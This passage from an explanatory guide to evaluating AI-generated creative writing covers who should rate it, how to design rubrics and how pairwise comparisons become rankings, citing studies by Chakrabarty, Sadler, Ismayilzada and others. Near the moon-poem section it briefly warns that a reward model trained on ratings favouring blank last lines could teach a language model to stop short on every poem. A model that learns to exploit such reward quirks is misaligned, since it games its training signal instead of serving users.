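Fine-tuning the AI brought the two groups' overall preferences into agreement. But this result is based on only 30 AI passages, one for each author, and Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o correct the passages' grammar and awkward phrasing before anyone judged them. They describe no similar editing of the human passages. The trained readers' preference on quality was also modest, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 64%.

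### What the general readers' disagreement means

When readers judged the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. This means that two general readers who see the same pair choose the same passage only about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance, while two trained readers agree roughly three times in four.

General readers preferred the AI's writing in 57% of their 2,850 judgements of the quality of prompted text, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The group's slight preference is therefore fairly secure, but one reader's verdict on one passage is almost no help in predicting what the next reader will choose.

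Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to diverse tastes, which they had expected, but carelessness would also lower kappa. They excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but a pair of full-length passages runs to 900 words, which takes far longer than that to read. Showing some readers the same pair again a week later would help separate the causes, since people with settled tastes should mostly repeat their choice, while people who guessed will often change it.

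General readers' explanations suggest that many of them had reasons for their judgments. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared explanations from 28 writers and 131 general readers. General readers tended to praise a passage because it flowed or was easy to follow. The writers' explanations were longer, averaging 126 words to the general readers' 79, and more often cited particular lines. The writers discussed the narrator's point of view or whether a metaphor was overdone, and different writers sometimes picked out the same image.

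One general reader asked of an imitation of David Foster Wallace, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so this would be a poor reason to call the passage a bad imitation. It is a more reasonable complaint about quality, because Chakrabarty and colleagues had asked readers who were judging quality to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. A reader who chose the smoother passage was following the instructions. Trained readers were asked the same question but seem to have applied their own idea of good writing. One of them later worried about having looked mainly for readability and passed over something more unusual.

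Chakrabarty and Dhillon also counted votes differently, taking the majority verdict on each pair. By that count, trained readers preferred the human writing for quality in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, compared with 73% of individual judgements. The two figures are compatible because a majority vote exaggerates a preference that most voters share. Both papers used the same writers and passages, so the later one doesn't independently confirm the earlier.

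### Judges who were also competitors

The trained readers had written the human passages, which makes them awkward judges. They came from a few American writing programmes, so some may have recognised a classmate's prose. They had also all done the exercise themselves and probably had views on how to do it.

Loyalty to human writers can't be the whole explanation, since the same readers preferred the fine-tuned AI. But they may have found the prompted AI text easier to recognise. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, identified 97% of the prompted AI passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the statistical model that Chakrabarty and colleagues fitted, a passage in the prompted round with a low Pangram score had a 69% chance of winning a trained reader's vote on quality, and one with a high score had a 31% chance. For general readers, the low-scoring passage had the lower chance,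 at 44% against 56%.

The trained readers may have disliked the clichés that make AI prose detectable. Or they may have suspected that a machine wrote the passage and marked it down for that, which can happen even when the author's name is hidden. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of the link between detectability and the trained readers' choices, and the experiment can't show how much of the rest was prejudice. It would have been better to recruit another set of trained readers who had written nothing for the study.

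Chakrabarty and colleagues treat their general readers as broadly representative of people who buy books, but they didn't require them to read fiction. They recruited people who were born in Britain or the United States, had a degree and had a clean record on Prolific. Someone who hasn't read a novel since university could meet those requirements and judge a passage of Han Kang, but is unlikely to buy her books.

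All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how either group would judge the models of late 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. That is close to the paper's own figure for general readers, but people who choose to take a quiz about AI writing aren't a random sample. Surge AI's Hemingway-bench covers some newer models, but its judges are all professional writers. Neither source shows whether trained and general readers still disagree as much as they did.

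### Sixty models and sixty people

Another experiment found an even sharper split with far simpler texts. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 members of the public and 60 AI models to write stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to use three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot.

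Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, whom Kaufman and Baer would probably call quasi-experts, rated 431 stories for creativity on a five-point scale. They rated the human stories higher, with an average of 3.58 against 2.33 for the AI stories. Another 96 people without such experience rated 273 of the same stories, with five people rating each story. They rated the AI stories higher, with an average of 3.65 against 2.45 for the human stories.

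To find out why, Ismayilzada and colleagues tested which measurable features of a story predicted its score. For experts, the strongest predictor of a high score was how much a story differed in meaning from the others written with the same three words. Non-experts scored stories higher when they had more distinct words and lower when they differed more from the rest. The researchers suggest that untrained readers mistake complexity for creativity.

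Another possible explanation for the gap is that the experts read more of the stories. The two experts read every story, while the non-experts read about 14 each, if the ratings were spread evenly. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. Anyone who reads hundreds of these stories will get tired of the phrase, but a person who reads 14 may see it only once or twice and like it. Giving some non-experts the whole set would show how much of the gap comes from expertise and how much from having read more. Until someone tests this, it is safer to let every rater read a good number of the outputs before scoring any.

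When Ismayilzada and colleagues asked non-experts how they told human stories from AI ones, they described the AI stories as wordy, convoluted and hard to read, and the human ones as more enjoyable. They guessed correctly whether a human or an AI had written a story 81% of the time. Yet they rated the AI stories higher for both creativity and effectiveness. Perhaps they took "creative" to mean elaborately worded, so an evaluator who wants to know what general readers enjoy should ask them that directly.

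### Deciding whom to ask

The choice of raters follows from what the evaluator wants to find out:

| Question | Raters |
|---|---|
| Is this poem or story good by the standards of people who write them? | Trained readers who work in that form |
| Will people like this greeting card or advertisement? | General readers from the intended audience |
| Does this passage sound like a particular author? | Trained readers, or people who have read a lot of that author |
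| Is this bedtime story any good? | Parents, with a children's author to say what is wrong with it |
| Has the model become a better writer? | Both groups, with separate results |

Raters need training in the kind of text they judge. Only one of the 28 writers in the MFA experiment was studying poetry, so the group might not judge villanelles well. Similarly, a specialist document needs a rater from the relevant profession.

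The number of raters depends on how well they agree. A standard formula, called Spearman–Brown, estimates the reliability of a panel's average score from the reliability of one rater:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of raters, r is the reliability of one rater and R is the reliability of their average. Kappa can serve as a rough estimate of r. With the trained readers' kappa of 0.41, a panel of three has a reliability of 0.68. With the general readers' 0.08, a panel of 19 reaches only 0.62. Reaching 0.80 would take six trained readers or 46 general ones. Ismayilzada and colleagues used five non-experts for each story, which they describe as the recommended minimum. But on literary passages like those in the MFA experiment, the reliability of five general readers would be about 0.30.

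This makes general readers less economical than they appear. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained readers $7.50 for each judgement of quality, so six judgements of a pair would cost $45. They paid general readers about $15 an hour. If a careful comparison with a written explanation takes six minutes, each one costs about $1.50, and 46 cost about $69.

An evaluator needs panels of this size only to get a dependable verdict on each output. To find out which of two models a group prefers overall, collecting three judgements on each of 200 pairs is better than collecting 60 on each of ten, because the result depends less on a few lucky outputs.

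Screening should remove people who don't do the work without removing people with unusual tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues required a short explanation of each choice, flagged readers whose explanations were generic or contradicted their choice, and used Pangram to detect AI-written explanations. An evaluator could also ask a question with a definite answer, such as who leaves the house at the end of the story, and set a minimum reading time based on the text's length. Reading 900 words in two minutes would still be quick. For trained readers, a trial in which they judge a few outputs and give their reasons is better evidence of skill than a degree.

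Screening general readers by how often they agree with experts would be wrong because it would select those who already share the experts' taste. The evaluation would then no longer measure what the audience thinks.

An evaluation that uses both groups should report their scores separately. In the story experiment, averaging the two groups equally gives both the human and the AI stories 3.0, which would hide the groups' strong and opposite preferences. In the MFA experiment, whether the AI comes out ahead depends on how the groups are weighted. Pooling all 3,300 judgements of the quality of prompted text gives the AI 53%, because general readers made most of them, while weighting the groups equally gives it 42%.

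If a developer pools choices from trained writers and general readers to train a reward model, the larger group will have more influence on how the language model writes. General readers are usually the larger group because they are easier to find. A developer who wants a single score should choose the group before collecting any ratings, to avoid the temptation to look at both groups' scores and publish the higher one. The developer should also name the group next to the result.

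## Writing criteria that fit the task

Amabile gave her judges no criteria. That can work when a dozen poets read one batch of poems. But a developer that collects ratings from hundreds of people over several months usually wants to know what a score of four out of five meant, and whether that meaning changed over time. Someone then has to write down what the raters should look for and decide how many kinds of output each set of criteria will cover.

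### Four designs

The simplest design is a single rubric for every task, like the eight criteria that Surge AI's judges scored. Because raters score every output on the same scales, a developer can see that a new model is wordier than the last one in both emails and stories. But a criterion that matters in one category can be meaningless in another. For example, a rater scoring a condolence note for humour can't tell whether a low score would count against the note or in its favour.

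Writing one rubric for each category avoids this. A rubric for bedtime stories can include whether a tired parent could read the sentences aloud, which doesn't matter for a legal memo. But the evaluator has to decide each output's category first, and will still judge a funny bedtime story and a soothing one by the same criteria.

A rubric for each prompt can be more exact, which is why physicians write criteria for individual conversations when they evaluate medical answers. For the chatbot that explained a government scheme, the rubric could require the application deadline. With creative work, however, the person writing the rubric may already have an answer in mind. Suppose a user asks for a story about a dragon who is afraid of the dark. If the rubric's author imagines the dragon lighting its cave with its own fire, they may award points for overcoming the fear. A story in which the dragon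 stays afraid and moves in with some bats would then lose points for being less predictable. Scores from different prompts are also hard to compare, since seven out of ten may be easy to get on one prompt and hard to get on another.

The remaining option is to ask raters for an overall rating with reasons, without giving them a list of criteria. Raters can then respond to anything in the output, and their reasons may show that they applied the wrong standard. But if one rater discusses only the ending and another only the dialogue, the evaluator doesn't know what either thought of the other part.

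The choice depends partly on whether a list of criteria written in advance can describe good work at all, a question teachers have argued about for much longer than AI developers have.

### Criteria that appear on reading

Sadler, who studied assessment at Griffith University in Australia, argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) that preset criteria often can't fully capture the quality of student work with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and performances. Since the mid-1990s, universities had increasingly graded such work with preset criteria, which students saw before starting the work.

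Sadler describes teachers who find a piece of work brilliant and then discover that its scores on the separate criteria add up to something ordinary. Sometimes they can't explain the difference. In other cases they can see that the work has a quality that matters a great deal but isn't on the list, because they only recognized it as a criterion when they read the work. They aren't supposed to count it, however, since a published list amounts to a promise that nothing else will affect the grade.

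A longer list of criteria wouldn't solve the problem. Published rubrics for written work commonly have six to twelve criteria, but Sadler once gathered more than 50 from such lists and could have added more. Criteria also affect one another. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and a rubric that scores each criterion separately misses all of these combinations. For example, plain words in a poem about the moon are dull if the thought is dull too, but they may be exactly right if the poem is also about a death.

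Most rubrics then add up the scores, so a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on any other. Sadler suspects that experienced markers don't always grade this way. They may require a minimum on every criterion, or let one outstanding quality decide the grade, and they may not know which rule they are using. He thinks adding is plainly wrong when an essay hardly addresses the question, because neat presentation shouldn't raise its grade at all. Kim and Runco multiply scores instead of adding them for much the same reason.

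When a work doesn't fit the scale, many markers change the scores. According to Sadler, university teachers generally trust their overall judgement more than the criterion scores, and commonly alter those scores until the total matches their judgement. They are reluctant to discuss this with students or colleagues because it could look like fudging. Sadler also quotes a 1963 observation that inexperienced markers of school compositions settled the total first and then divided the points among the categories.

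If people who rate AI outputs do the same, developers can easily misread the results. A 4 for coherence may mean that the story is coherent, or that the rater liked the story and raised the coherence score to get a higher total. Sadler also noticed that markers often agree on a grade while disagreeing about the criteria, which makes sense if they chose the grade first.

His evidence is limited because he drew these observations from conversations with academics, some of whom recognised a problem only after he had described it, and he doesn't say how often the problems occur. He also doesn't think traditional holistic grading is reliable. Markers can be too harsh on a middling essay after reading several excellent ones, and their standards drift when they have many essays to mark.

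### Why write them down anyway

Sadler also sets out the usual defence of preset criteria. Students who know the criteria can aim at them and can see how the teacher arrived at a grade. The same criteria apply to everyone, so a student's grade doesn't depend on how good the rest of the class is.

People who rely on the ratings given to a language model have a right to an explanation of them. Suppose one rater gives a poem extra credit for an ingenious form that the rubric doesn't mention. Another rater admires the form of a rival model's poem just as much but sticks to the rubric. The first model now ranks higher only because of who happened to read which poem. An unwritten criterion may also be a prejudice. A rater who feels that a story "lacks something" may have spotted a real weakness or may just suspect that a machine wrote it, and nobody else can tell which.

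Evaluators have good reason to write criteria down, but they don't have to write them all in advance. A rater who finds an unexpected merit can name it, quote the lines that show it, and check whether the other outputs in the comparison have it too. The evaluator can then add it to the rubric for the next batch, since adding it mid-batch would be unfair to the outputs that raters had already scored.

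Written criteria will still miss some qualities that raters can recognise but not name. Sadler thinks a few may be impossible to put into words even in principle. The best an evaluator can do with those is check whether a second rater, who hasn't heard the first one's opinion, pauses at the same place in the text.

### Fourteen tests for a short story

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) got their criteria from writers. They began with the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, in which people do tasks such as finding unusual uses for an object. Scorers judge the answers on four qualities: fluency (how many ideas), flexibility (how many kinds of idea), originality, and elaboration (how much detail).

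Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to judge finished stories instead of the thinking behind them. They asked eight experts, including professors of creative writing and a screenwriter, how they would measure each of the four qualities in fiction. The experts proposed 126 measures. The researchers grouped these into 14 tests, which they named the Torrance Test of Creative Writing.

Each test is a yes-or-no question, and the rater must give a reason for the answer. Most of the questions call for judgement, unlike those on the checklist for the moon poem. For example, a rater can't determine by counting whether an ending feels "natural and earned". Another test is whether the story uses idiom, metaphor or allusion in a sophisticated way. Experts tended to pass stories that used such devices sparingly and to fail those whose figurative language was overwrought or confusing, so the imitation of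 Rita Mae Brown would probably have failed this test.

To try out the tests, the researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, by authors including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, and had GPT-4 summarise each plot in one sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every summary. With the originals, this made 48 stories, averaging 1,400 words. Ten new experts read them in sets of four stories that shared a plot, without knowing who had written which. Three experts applied all 14 tests to each story, giving 2,016 verdicts.

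| Test | *New Yorker* stories: passed | AI stories: passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, satisfying whole | 92% | 37% | 0.27 |
| Pacing | 94% | 41% | 0.39 |
| Balance of scene and summary | 92% | 39% | 0.27 |
| Metaphor, idiom and allusion | 89% | 19% | 0.37 |
| Ending | 92% | 20% | 0.48 |
| Balance of inner and outer life | 92% | 24% | 0.32 |
| Range of perspectives | 72% | 15% | 0.44 |
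| Surprising but fitting turns | 89% | 20% | 0.39 |
| Original form | 64% | 4% | 0.41 |
| Free of clichés | 92% | 22% | 0.40 |
| Original theme or idea | 75% | 10% | 0.66 |
| World believable to the senses | 94% | 39% | 0.33 |
| Developed characters | 61% | 14% | 0.31 |
| Meaning below the surface | 89% | 6% | 0.66 |

Overall, the *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests, compared with 30% for Claude 1.3's stories, 28% for GPT-4's and 9% for GPT-3.5's. The model results are dated, since all three models are more than three years old. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because they worked from a one-sentence plot and their drafts were too short, so the researchers had them expand the stories repeatedly until they were nearly as long as the originals.

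The agreement figures are more useful to someone writing a rubric. They average 0.41 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Perhaps surprisingly, experts agreed less about coherence than about the originality of a theme. The wording may partly explain this. Experts had to judge coherence by whether the story's elements form a "unified, engaging, and satisfying whole", which combines three questions, so an expert who finds a story unified but boring has no right answer to give. Splitting the questions up would probably raise agreement.

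The choice of stories may also explain part of the difference. AI stories passed the test for an original theme only 10% of the time, so most were easy cases. On coherence, Claude's stories passed 56% of the time, and raters have more to disagree about when a story is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. A kappa of 0.66 for theme therefore doesn't show that experts would agree as well about stories that were all fairly good.

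Experts agreed more on how many tests a story passed than on which ones, with a correlation of 0.69 between their totals. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a reason to use all 14 tests together. Sadler noticed something similar about grades and criteria. But some of the correlation must come from the wide gap between the *New Yorker* stories and the rest, which most readers would have noticed without any tests.

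The tests also suit literary short stories in particular. The eight experts refined their measures after reading a story from *The New Yorker*, and all the human stories came from the same magazine. A rater who applied the tests to a fable would have to fail it for lacking complex characters and sensory detail, although a fable needs neither. It is safest to treat the Torrance Test as a rubric for literary short stories and to write separate criteria for fables.

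### A rubric for very short stories

A rubric for a narrower genre, such as microfiction, can require things that would be faults elsewhere. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues, 2025) defines microfiction as stories of up to 300 words. One by Edmundo Valadés is a single sentence about crazy sirens that howl around the city in search of Ulysses, and the reader has to connect the sirens to both ambulances and the *Odyssey*.

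GrAImes, a protocol for evaluating Spanish microfiction, has 15 questions modelled on the reports that publishers commission about manuscripts. Five are open-ended and ten use a five-point scale. Raters first describe the story's plot and theme, which shows whether they followed it. They then rate, among other things, whether the story allows readings beyond the literal one, whether it needs the reader's participation to complete its meaning, and whether they would give it as a present.

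Five literary scholars tried the protocol on six stories by human authors. The ICC was 0.87 for whether a story allowed other readings and −0.72 for whether they would give it as a present. A negative ICC means the scholars differed more over each story than the stories differed from one another. These must be figures for the panel's average, because an ICC for one rater out of five can't fall below −0.25. An average ICC of 0.87 corresponds to about 0.57 for a single scholar. Questions of taste didn't always divide the scholars, since the ICC for wanting to read more such stories was 0.75. With only six stories, all of these figures are fairly uncertain.

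In another trial, 16 members of a reading club answered the same questions about six AI stories. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote three, and the other three came from Monterroso, a version of the much older GPT-2 that the researchers had trained on Spanish microfiction. The readers gave Monterroso's stories an average of 4.4 out of 5 for needing the reader's participation, and ChatGPT's 2.8.

Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues treat this as a sign that Monterroso's stories engaged their readers. It could equally mean that the stories made little sense, so readers had to invent a meaning. The same readers gave his stories 1.9 for credibility, against 4.2 for ChatGPT's, and were less keen to read more of his. In microfiction, a gap is a merit if readers can fill it and a fault if nobody can, but a story can get a 5 on this question either way. Asking raters what they filled the gap with would help. If most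 of them have an answer, and the answers have something in common, the gap probably works.

Another of the questions is whether the story reminds the rater of another text. A 5 might be praise in a genre that relies on allusion, but it might also mean that the story is derivative. A rubric should specify which end of each scale is good.

### Easy points

Even when the criteria are clear, a rubric can give most of its points for the wrong things. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, re-examined the ratings of 30 Korean argumentative essays. School students wrote six of them, and four AI models, told to write at elementary, middle or high school level, wrote the other 24. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth a total of 100 points. The AI essays averaged 71.8 and the students' essays 53.4.

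Two criteria, spelling and a suitably formal register, produced 44.7% of that gap. An essay earned all ten points for spelling if fewer than 1% of its words had errors. The AI essays received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. The students scored higher on creative content, averaging 4.4 out of 10 against the AI's 1.4, and on natural Korean phrasing, averaging 3.9 out of 5 against 2.7.

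The students' lead on those two criteria is uncertain because the readers barely agreed about them. The single-reader ICC was 0.61 for the total score but only 0.19 for creative content and 0.09 for natural phrasing. On phrasing, one reader gave every model a higher average than the students, and another gave every model a lower one. The scales probably added to the disagreement. They allowed only 0 or 10 for creative content and 0 or 5 for natural phrasing, so two readers with slightly different opinions of an essay could give it opposite scores.

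Of the readers' 1,440 scores, 47 fell between the values printed in the rubric, which doesn't define intermediate scores. Park and Han have no record of the reasons, but the readers seem to have been adjusting the scale to fit the text.

The AI essays still lead by about ten points out of 85 without the two formal criteria, which gave them easy points. A more serious problem is that no criterion covered whether an essay suited its school level. Models told to write like elementary school pupils got full marks for perfect spelling, though a rater judging how well they followed that instruction might have taken marks off.

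The study is small, and its six student essays can't represent students in general. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set were by AI, and they guessed each essay's author as they scored it. Still, the arithmetic shows how a rubric's points for spelling can produce a large lead. A criterion that almost every output meets works better as a pass-or-fail check, which can catch the rare failure without adding points to everything else.

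### Whether experts can say what they look for

All these rubrics are based on the assumption that people who judge well can explain how they do it. Two recent experiments with AI models test that assumption only indirectly.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to get a small language model to predict nine experts' scores for business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. They adjusted the model separately for each expert, using only the expert's professional background in one version and adding the expert's own account of how they scored in another. The second version matched a smaller share of scores exactly for seven of the nine experts, a larger share for one and the same share for the other. In the worst case, the share fell from 32% to 18%. If experts can describe their standards, adding their accounts should have improved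 the predictions.

The experts may not have scored by the rules they stated. Lin and colleagues collected those rules after the scoring, so the experts may have been justifying decisions they had made on other grounds. The fault may also lie with the model, or with the method of adjusting it, which researchers have mostly used to change individual facts. A person reading the same criteria might have made better use of them. An easy test would be to give one expert's written criteria to another expert and check whether their scores move closer together.

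Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured which of about 1,200 concepts one model can convey to another. The first model labels a set of texts according to an instruction, such as checking whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees only the texts and labels and tries to reconstruct the instruction. The first model then follows the reconstructed instruction on new texts, and the researchers compare its labels with those the original instruction would have produced.

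Models did well on concepts that depend on one part of a text, such as the surprise at the end of a joke. They did worse on concepts that depend on a text's whole structure, such as the coherence of a story's world, though the trend suggested that stronger models might manage them. They seemed to reach a limit on concepts tied to social identity, such as a comic voice. People agreed moderately or well on 76% of the concepts that models struggled with, so the limit lies in the models. People seem to share some standards that are hard to put into an instruction, at least when models do both the writing and the reading.

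Rubrics can omit important qualities because they are hard to define. A rubric for comic monologues, for example, might describe a punchline precisely but leave out voice, so a monologue with good jokes and no distinct voice would get full marks. It would be better to keep voice as a criterion and show raters some monologues that have it. Spangher and colleagues found only limited evidence that examples helped models with hard-to-define concepts, but human raters can draw on a lifetime of listening to funny people.

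### A layered rubric for the moon poem

A rubric for the moon poem can combine several of these designs. If the whole prompt is "Write an eight-line poem about the moon", the binding constraints come from that sentence. The craft criteria come from the category, short lyric, and would work equally well for a lyric about a river. An open line lets raters record merits and faults that the rubric's author didn't foresee, and a holistic rating covers the poem as a whole.

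| Layer | What the rater asks | How the rater answers |
|---|---|---|
| Binding constraints | Is it a poem? Does it have eight lines? Is it about the moon? | Yes, no or disputed, with a reason for "disputed" |
| Craft: image | Does an image make the moon, or anything else, look different? | 1: only stock comparisons. 3: one fresh image that leads nowhere. 5: an image that later lines build on |
| Craft: sound and line | Do the rhythm and line breaks suit what the poem is saying? | 1: clumsy, or padded to fit. 3: smooth but mechanical. 5: the sound adds to the sense |
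| Craft: movement | Does the poem get anywhere? | 1: the lines could go in almost any order. 3: a clear order, but no change. 5: the end alters how the beginning reads |
| Craft: feeling | How does the reader learn what the speaker feels? | 1: the speaker announces it. 3: a mixture. 5: the details are enough |
| Open line | Is there a merit or fault that the questions above miss? | Point to it and say what it does |
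| Overall | How good is the poem? | 1 to 5, with a reason if this is more than a point away from the average craft score |

The evaluator doesn't add the scores from different layers together, because a beautiful image can't make up for a poem about the wrong subject. Raters can give an overall rating that differs from the craft scores, so they don't need to quietly adjust the craft scores to match their overall opinion. If several raters explain that they liked a poem more than its craft scores suggest, the evaluator learns that a criterion is missing.

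Before using the rubric, the evaluator should look for cases where it fails. Sadler suggests finding excellent works that don't excel on every criterion, and works that do well on every criterion but aren't very good. A comic poem in which the moon complains about astronauts might be excellent and still get a 1 for feeling, so comic verse needs different craft criteria.

Here are two invented answers to the prompt. The last line of the second poem is blank.

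| Line | Lantern poem | Thumbnail poem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The moon is shining in the night, | The moon was a thumbnail the week you left. |
| 2 | It fills the world with silver light. | Then half a plate, left in the rack to dry. |
| 3 | It is so round, it is so high, | Then almost light enough to read your note. |
| 4 | A lovely lantern in the sky. | Full, and I read it. |
| 5 | It watches while we go to sleep | Then almost. I had learned to skip the middle. |
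| 6 | Above the mountains and the deep. | Then half a plate. I ate standing up. |
| 7 | Oh moon, you make the evening bright, | A thumbnail, and the kitchen going dark. |
| 8 | I love to see your gentle light. | |

On the three-question checklist, the lantern poem scores three out of three. The thumbnail poem scores three if the rater counts the blank line and two if not, so the best it can do is tie. The layered rubric gives the two poems very different results:

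| | Lantern poem | Thumbnail poem |
|---|---|---|
| Binding constraints | Yes to all three | Eight lines: disputed |
| Image | 1 | 5 |
| Sound and line | 2 | 4 |
| Movement | 1 | 5 |
| Feeling | 1 | 4 |
| Open line | Nothing to add | The missing line is the new moon |
| Overall | 1 | 5 |

The lantern poem gets a 2 for sound because its metre is steady, although it uses "light" twice to complete its rhymes. Nobody would notice if its couplets were reordered. In the thumbnail poem, the half plate is first an image of the moon and later someone's supper. The speaker never mentions being unhappy, but eating standing up is a fairly well-worn sign of loneliness, so the poem gets a 4 for feeling. Another rater might find the whole poem sentimental and give it 3s, but the evaluator could still see what the two raters disagreed about.

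### Whether the blank line counts

One could object that an empty line isn't a line. Readers don't count the gaps between stanzas, and if they did, a poem in two four-line stanzas would have nine lines. If empty lines don't count, the thumbnail poem has seven lines, and a user who counts them could reasonably think the model made a mistake.

The blank eighth line stands for the new moon. The moon has eight named phases, and the seven written lines go through the visible ones in order, from the first crescent to the last, leaving only the dark one. The blank isn't a stanza break, because no lines follow it. The pattern shows that the blank is deliberate, so the rater has more to go on than the missing line itself. A user who asked for eight lines is also the reader most likely to count them and wonder why the last is missing.

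The blank line should therefore count as the eighth, unless the request suggests that the user needs eight lines of words. If the poem has to fit a tune or fill a printed card, for example, it fails the constraint. The rater should then answer "no" and lower the overall rating, but leave the craft scores alone, so that the developer can see that the model wrote a good poem that the user couldn't use. The rating software also has to keep empty lines at the end of an output, or the rater will see only a seven-line poem.

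This decision needs a limit, especially if a developer will train a model on the ratings. If a reward model learned to favour missing last lines, a language model trained with it could soon stop one line early on every subject. The evaluator should add the decision to the rubric for the next batch and include the reason, which is that an empty line counts when the reader can infer from the other lines what belongs there. A seven-line poem about the moon's craters would still be marked as one line short under that rule.

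## Running the rating session: comparisons, scores and hidden authorship

After choosing the raters and criteria, the evaluator must decide how raters will record their opinions. Numerical scores and pairwise comparisons can produce different winners from the same raters with the same opinions.

### Two stories and five raters

Suppose five raters read two ghost stories. Story P is a competent tale about a haunted hotel. Story Q is about the same hotel, but the narrator is the lift. Each rater scores both stories out of five and, if asked to choose, would pick the one they scored higher.

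| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story P | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Mean 3.0 |
| Story Q | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Mean 3.2 |
| Choice | Q | Q | P | P | P | P wins 3 to 2 |

Q has the higher mean, but P wins the vote. The two raters who love Q score it two points above P, while the three who dislike it score it only one point below. The mean reflects the size of these gaps, but a vote counts strong and slight preferences equally.

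Which result matters depends on how the story will be used. If a user wants one story to read aloud to a group of strangers, P is the safer choice. If the user will look through ten drafts and keep one, a draft that delights some readers is more useful than one that all of them find acceptable.

Q's lead also depends on how the raters use the scale. If the two enthusiasts never gave a 5 and had given Q a 4 instead, its mean would have been 2.8 and P would have won by both methods. Comparison avoids this problem because a strict rater and a generous one can make the same choice. Raters also have less need to remember a standard when both texts are on the screen.

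But a comparison can't show that both outputs are bad. Raters have to pick a winner even when both poems are bad, so a model could beat last year's version 70% of the time and still write bad poems. Scoring each poem separately would reveal this, because raters could give both a 1.

An evaluator can collect both kinds of judgement, as Surge AI did for Hemingway-bench, and should report the spread of the scores as well as the mean. None of the raters found Q average, but a reader who sees only its mean of 3.2 would assume that most of them did.

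The reward model's training also depends on whether the developer keeps all five choices or only the majority's. If the developer records only that P beat Q, the reward model learns nothing from the two raters who chose the lift.

### Turning choices into a ranking

With more than a few outputs or models, an evaluator needs a way to combine many choices into one ranking. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength, s, and uses the strengths to predict how often one will beat another:

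P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

If two competitors have equal strengths, each should win half the time. The odds that i wins simplify to exp(s_i − s_j), so the gap between the two strengths is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose model A beats model B in 14 of 20 comparisons:

s_A − s_B = ln(14/6) ≈ 0.85

Only the difference between two strengths affects the prediction, so strengths of 0.85 and 0 give the same prediction as 10.85 and 10. Software therefore usually fixes one strength at zero or sets the average to zero.

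The model can also predict the results of comparisons that were never run. If B beats a third AI model, C, in 14 of 20 comparisons, the gap between A and C should be about 1.69, and A should beat C about 84% of the time. This prediction assumes that a single number can describe how good each AI model is. But readers might prefer A's jokes to B's plots, B's plots to C's descriptions, and C's descriptions to A's jokes, and no set of three strengths could reproduce that cycle.

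Twenty comparisons is also a small sample. With 14 wins out of 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for A's win rate is about 48% to 85%, so the two models might be equally good. If A had won all 20, the formula would give an infinite gap, and the evaluator would need more comparisons or an extra assumption to get a finite estimate.

A Bradley-Terry strength doesn't distinguish a divided audience from an undecided one. Story Q won two votes out of five, which puts it about 0.41 below P. It would have the same strength if every rater had been nearly undecided but leaned slightly towards P. Developers often train reward models with the same formula, so a reward model can learn how often people choose one kind of story over another without learning whether the people in the minority care more.

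### Comparative judgement in schools

Schools use the same approach to assess writing and call it comparative judgement. The psychologist Louis Thurstone described in 1927 how to build a scale from judgements of pairs. Teachers read two essays at a time and decide which is better, instead of marking each one against a rubric. Software pairs each essay with several others, shares the pairs among the teachers, and fits a Bradley-Terry or similar model to their choices to place every essay on one measurement scale.

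Teachers don't have to compare every possible pair. A set of 30 essays makes 435 pairs, but if each essay appears in ten comparisons, the teachers make only 150. Several teachers contribute to each essay's position, so one severe teacher has less effect on a pupil's result than it would under ordinary marking.

The scale still doesn't show which essays deserve to pass. A school can add essays whose grades it already knows and see where the new ones fall among them. An evaluator of AI stories could likewise include a few human-written stories that readers know to be good, mediocre or poor.

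Comparative judgement suits work that people find easier to judge as a whole than to describe, a difficulty Sadler raised about preset criteria. It is less useful to a pupil who wants to know why an essay did badly, because the teachers may have recorded only their choices. A developer trying to improve a model has the same problem unless raters write down their reasons.

### Choices taken from Reddit votes

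Evaluators can also use choices that people have already made for their own amusement. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as the winner. This gave 43,827 pairs for training reward models and another 2,480 for testing them.

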